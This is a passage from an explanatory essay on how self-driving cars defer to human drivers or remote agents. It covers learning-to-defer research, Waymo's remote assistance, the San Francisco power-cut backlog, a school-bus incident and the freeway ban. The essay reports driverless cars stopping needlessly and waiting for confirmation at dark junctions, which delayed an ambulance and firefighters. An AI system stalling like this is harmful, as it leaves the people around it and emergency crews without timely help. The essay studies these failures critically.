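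The car can also monitor the driver. If a camera detects that the driver is asleep or has turned away, the car can stop instead of asking them to take over. But a camera can't reliably detect that an alert driver has misread the roadworks. Feng discusses cars that could check the driver's understanding by asking a question, such as which lane is open. Answering takes attention, though, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 90 metres during a three-second exchange.

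The most convincing reply is to build cars that can stop without help, so that a driver who is ready can assist but safety doesn't depend on it. Regulation 157 already requires the car to stop itself if the driver doesn't respond. This ability doesn't help if the driver responds quickly but badly, and stopping in a live lane has its own dangers. A car could reduce the first problem by continuing to brake or steer while the driver takes in the situation, but it would then need a way to decide whose judgement to trust.

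### Deferring to a driver whose performance changes

The deferral rule from earlier, which hands a decision to whoever has the lower expected loss, usually treats the human's reliability as constant. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, let it change over time. Their system defers at time t if

Pₜ(expert is right | x) ≥ P(model is right | x)

A recurrent network estimates the left side by tracking how often the expert has been right recently and learning how accuracy tends to rise or fall during a session.

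Suppose a car's plan has a 2.5% crash risk in some scene. Its driver is alert half the time and drowsy the other half, and would have a 1% risk when alert and 3% when drowsy. A rule based on the driver's average risk of 2% would always hand over control. A rule based on the driver's current state would hand over control only when the driver was alert, which lowers the average risk to 1.75%. If the car could also stop with a 1.5% risk, it should stop whenever the driver was drowsy, which lowers the average to 1.25%.

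Mou and colleagues tested their method on image labelling, chest X-rays and hate speech, but not on driving. For images, they simulated experts from the accuracy records of three real people. With the simulated expert whose accuracy fell most sharply, the human and machine together were 93.7% accurate, compared with 90.4% under a standard system that ignored time. The gains with the other two were about 2 points and 1 point. Gains were similar when the researchers replayed the people's actual answers, although the smallest could be due to chance. In the X-ray test, the researchers exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

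Most of the benefit came from the learned pattern over time. Without feedback about the expert's answers, the system lost at most 0.36 percentage points. This is encouraging for cars, because a driver might take over only a few times a month, far too rarely to build a useful record of successes and failures. A car could instead learn how takeovers tend to get worse with time since the driver last steered, and combine this with data from its cabin camera.

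The pattern could still be wrong for a particular driver, and a system that rarely defers can't detect that the driver has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to collect feedback. With a medical image, this takes a few minutes of a radiologist's time, but on a motorway it would mean handing control to a possibly drowsy driver when the car didn't need help.

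## What robotaxi fleets show about stopping and asking for help

A robotaxi has no driver who can take over, so when it needs a person's judgement, it has to ask someone remotely. Waymo is the leading operator in the United States. In 2025 and 2026, some of its cars stopped unnecessarily, and others failed to stop when they should have.

### How a Waymo car asks for help

Waymo's letter to US Senator Edward Markey (2026) describes how the company's cars ask for help. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of remote staff, and the system assigns the question to a free agent with the right certification. The agent answers it or suggests a path, for example around an obstacle. The car keeps steering and braking itself throughout, and it can reject the advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross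 it. Afterwards the agent returns to the pool, and nobody watches a particular car continuously.

A car that asks for help is abstaining only if it holds back while it waits for an answer. Waymo's cars also send questions when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of just over 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. Half of the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. A separate American team deals with collisions and the police.

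According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), treats the longer delay as a safety risk and cites research in which 300 milliseconds made remote driving dangerous. But that research concerns people steering a car from a distance. When the car keeps control, a quarter of a second matters little compared with the time an agent needs to understand the scene. Waymo puts the average wait for an answer at "a matter of seconds", but its letter doesn't give the longest waits, which would be more informative.

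Waymo also withheld how often its cars request help, calling it a trade secret. Markey's office asked seven companies for this figure and all seven refused. Waymo's staffing implies an upper limit, though the true rate could be far lower. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or 340 miles for every hour that an agent is on duty. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the agents can give at most about one for every three miles of driving.

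Tesla gives its remote staff more power. It told Markey in a letter that they can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it directly at up to 10 miles per hour. Driving a car remotely could clear a blocked junction without a tow truck, but it makes connection delays matter much more. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but the company had never used it outside training.

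### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing in response to questions from the California Public Utilities Commission.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic lights fail; Waymo's cars cross these junctions without notable problems |
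| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for help rise far above their usual number and answers slow down; some cars wait at dark junctions |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and has the cars park or return to their depots |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they usually could. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But under a protocol from the early days of the service, they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and they waited in place until someone replied.

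Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, nearly two per car, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Some accounts misreported the stops as 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings.

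Stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026). The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars and that first responders moved two others (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

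Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in questions about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. This raises the threshold for abstaining in one known situation and should shorten the queue of requests, but it also means fewer human checks at junctions where other drivers are least predictable.

### Why average staffing doesn't cover a bad evening

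Waymo plans its staffing from forecasts of trips and mileage and from how often cars request help in each city at different times of day. This works if the cars request help for unrelated reasons. During the power cut, hundreds of cars with the same software had the same problem, so they requested help at the same time.

Suppose 800 cars share 20 agents, each answer takes an agent 30 seconds, and a car that asks for help cannot move until it gets an answer. On an ordinary evening, each car asks once per hour of driving. About seven agents are busy at a time, and fewer than one request in 10,000 has to wait for a free agent. Then the power fails, and each car needs help at a junction with dead traffic lights after every two minutes of driving. The agents can still give only 40 answers a minute, so each car gets one every 20 minutes and spends 18 of those minutes stopped.

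| Situation | Agents | Average wait for a free agent | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 20 | Almost none | About 7 |
| Power cut, cars ask at every dark junction | 20 | 17.5 minutes | 720 |
| The same, with twice the staff | 40 | 7.5 minutes | 640 |
| Power cut, cars ask at one dark junction in ten | 20 | Under a minute | About 30 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why hiring more people is a poor remedy. The fleet would need about 160 agents, eight times the usual number, to keep up with questions at every junction, and nearly all of them would be idle on other days. Cutting the questions by 90% works almost as well with the original 20 agents.

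Real queues can be worse than this. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Answering the car at the back of such a line achieves nothing until someone frees the car at the front. The commentary also suggests that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests cope badly with overload. "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, told Mexico Business News in *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

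For a fleet, the deferral rule's penalty for asking should include the delay that each question causes for every car behind it in the queue. A single car can't calculate this delay, so the operator has to manage demand centrally. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey in a letter that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and can take robotaxis out of service when the staff are close to capacity. Waymo also withdrew its cars, but nearly an hour after the surge began.

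A car also needs a fallback for when the answer to its request for help is late. Waymo's cars can find a place to pull over if they lose the connection, but the connection still works when there is a long queue of requests, and some cars waited at the junction. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, wrote in its own letter that a truck without an answer would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. That is a better default if the truck has somewhere to go and can get there without the answer.

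### Complaints from first responders and the Fourth of July

At a March 2026 hearing, city officials told San Francisco's supervisors that stalled cars were turning emergency crews into "default roadside assistance". Patrick Rabbitt of the city's fire department said that firefighters can't always reach Waymo by phone. When they do get through, the remote staff sometimes can't move the car. The day before the hearing, a Waymo in Austin had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, delaying it by about two minutes, according to AI Directory. AI Directory also reports complaints that Waymo's cars often block fire station exits in San Francisco and ignore police hand signals in Austin.

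These complaints don't show how often robotaxis block emergency vehicles, and human drivers block ambulances too. But a firefighter can shout at a human driver, who will usually move within seconds. To address this difference, California law requires operators, from July 2026, to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) describes a federal bill that covers hotlines and training for first responders.

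On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic afterwards, as ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports, and some ran out of power and needed towing. Entrepreneur reports that some people were stuck behind the robotaxis for over three hours. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of Waymos waiting behind a disabled one at a junction. Human drivers gradually realised that the line wasn't moving and overtook it.

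Waymo blamed extreme congestion and, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*, also mentioned unplanned road closures. Nothing published shows that requests for help caused this gridlock, so it isn't a second case of the December backlog. The gridlock does show how stops spread through a fleet. Waiting behind a stationary vehicle is sensible if that vehicle is about to move, but when every car does this, one breakdown can block a street.

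### When the person gives the wrong answer

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Novi, Michigan. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

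The car was right to stop and asked the right question, but the human's answer made things worse. Markey's office wonders whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain the mistake. A signal delay of a fraction of a second also matters little when the car and the bus are both standing still.

The case also shows that the assurance that a car can reject bad advice may not always hold. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because it detects the cyclist itself. But if it asks whether a bus is loading children, it may be too uncertain to overrule a wrong answer.

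It could still combine the answer with its own estimate. Suppose the car puts the chance that the signals are active at 95%, and agents get such questions right 99% of the time. By Bayes' rule, after a "No" the chance is still

0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 16%

That is far too high to drive past a group of children, so the car should keep waiting or ask a second agent. If the car's own estimate had been 50%, the same "No" would have lowered the chance to 1%. The car should therefore double-check any answer that contradicts strong evidence from its sensors, even when the agent who gave it is very reliable.

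Remote staff were only part of the school-bus problem. Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update their software, after some cars slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on. Austin's school district counted five incidents in November, after an earlier update, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

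In an earlier case, in May 2021, a driverless Waymo minivan got stuck at a lane closed by traffic cones in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo said afterwards that its remote staff had given the van incorrect guidance, which made it harder to get back on its route.

### Driving on into closed lanes

The most serious regulatory action against Waymo in 2026 concerned cars that kept driving when they should have stopped. In June, the company recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The recall report, quoted in Jacobs's *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, lists one incident on 11 April, five in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. In the Bay Area cases, the cars drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands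 of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some cars had also passed ramp-closure signs.

Waymo gave two possible causes, "failing to recognize the construction zone" and giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the first case, the car has no reason to ask for help, so adding remote staff would make no difference. In the second, the car may detect the cones and still choose the wrong plan, as TransFuser++ did in simulation when a vehicle was across its path.

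Twelve of the thirteen incidents happened on just two dates. All the cars run the same software, so if one makes a mistake at a closure, the next car to arrive is likely to repeat it. An ensemble whose members all learned from the same recordings has the same weakness. An operator can use the first incident as a warning and close that stretch of road to the whole fleet, but only if someone notices the incident quickly.

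Waymo stopped its freeway service in May and resumed it in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, a rolling road block that holds back all traffic behind the patrol vehicles. Video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

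On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The ban has no end date, and Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other such situations before the DMV lifts it.

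Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets but kept testing with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Within days of the ban, it filed two more safety recalls (SlashGear, *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*, 2026).

Waymo points out that the November encounters on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries. Many near misses cause none, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if cars kept driving into places where people work on foot. It is more troubling that the incidents recurred after a recall aimed at exactly this kind of scene. Construction zones differ in their cones, signs and lane layouts, so a software update can fix the layouts engineers know about and still fail on a new one.

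A fleet can be both too cautious and not cautious enough on the same night. On 4 July, while dozens of Waymo cars stood still in traffic, at least two others drove over lit fireworks, and one of them caught fire. Changing a single threshold for stopping can't fix both problems, so Waymo needs a better way to tell which scenes are dangerous.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. In its letter to Markey, Waymo said its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had in the same areas. By November 2026, it was citing a 95% reduction, along with 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury.

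These differences are so large that the comparison would have to be very unfair to produce them if the cars were really more dangerous than people. The exact percentages are less certain because serious crashes are rare. Suppose human drivers would have had 30 such crashes over the same distance and Waymo had three. That is a 90% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval, accounting for chance alone, runs from about 71% to 98%. Waymo also chose the human benchmark, so a check by outsiders would be valuable.

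Independent evidence is more limited. The Los Angeles Times, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. This supports the company's claim of improvement but does not compare Waymo with human drivers. Raw crash counts are even less useful. According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 self-driving vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026 up to 19 November. Without the distance each company drove, this mostly shows that Waymo has the most cars on the road.

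A low crash rate is compatible with everything else in this section. The statistics cover only collisions, so they leave out an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late and a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. They also average over all kinds of driving. Waymo's driverless service started on California's freeways only in November 2025, so most of the 127 million miles probably came from slower streets. A low crash rate on those streets is weak evidence of safety in construction zones at freeway speed.

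Stopping may even contribute to the low crash rate, because a car that waits at every doubtful junction will hit fewer things. But waiting also delays the drivers and emergency crews around it, so a fair comparison with human drivers would count both crashes and delays. California already requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo normally claims confidentiality for these figures and made an exception for those from the power cut.

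### What triggers a request?

None of these incidents tests a particular uncertainty estimate, because the operators don't publish what makes a car ask for help. Waymo mentions only "an ambiguous situation". The trigger could be disagreement between models, a low score from a single model or a handwritten rule. The confirmations at dark traffic lights look most like a rule, since Waymo describes them as a protocol and reduced them by giving the cars information about the power cut. If so, the December backlog is evidence about the drawbacks of asking for help, but not about whether methods such as RIP's variance would have triggered requests at better moments.

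The public record is also a biased sample. A car that stops at a confusing junction, gets the right answer in five seconds and drives on won't appear in the news or in a recall report. The 1,593 long stops are unusual because they can be compared with a rough total, the 7,000 crossings. For the school buses and construction zones, nobody outside the company can work out how often the cars stopped correctly. To judge a trigger for asking for help, researchers would need logs that show every request, what the car would have done without help, and what happened next.
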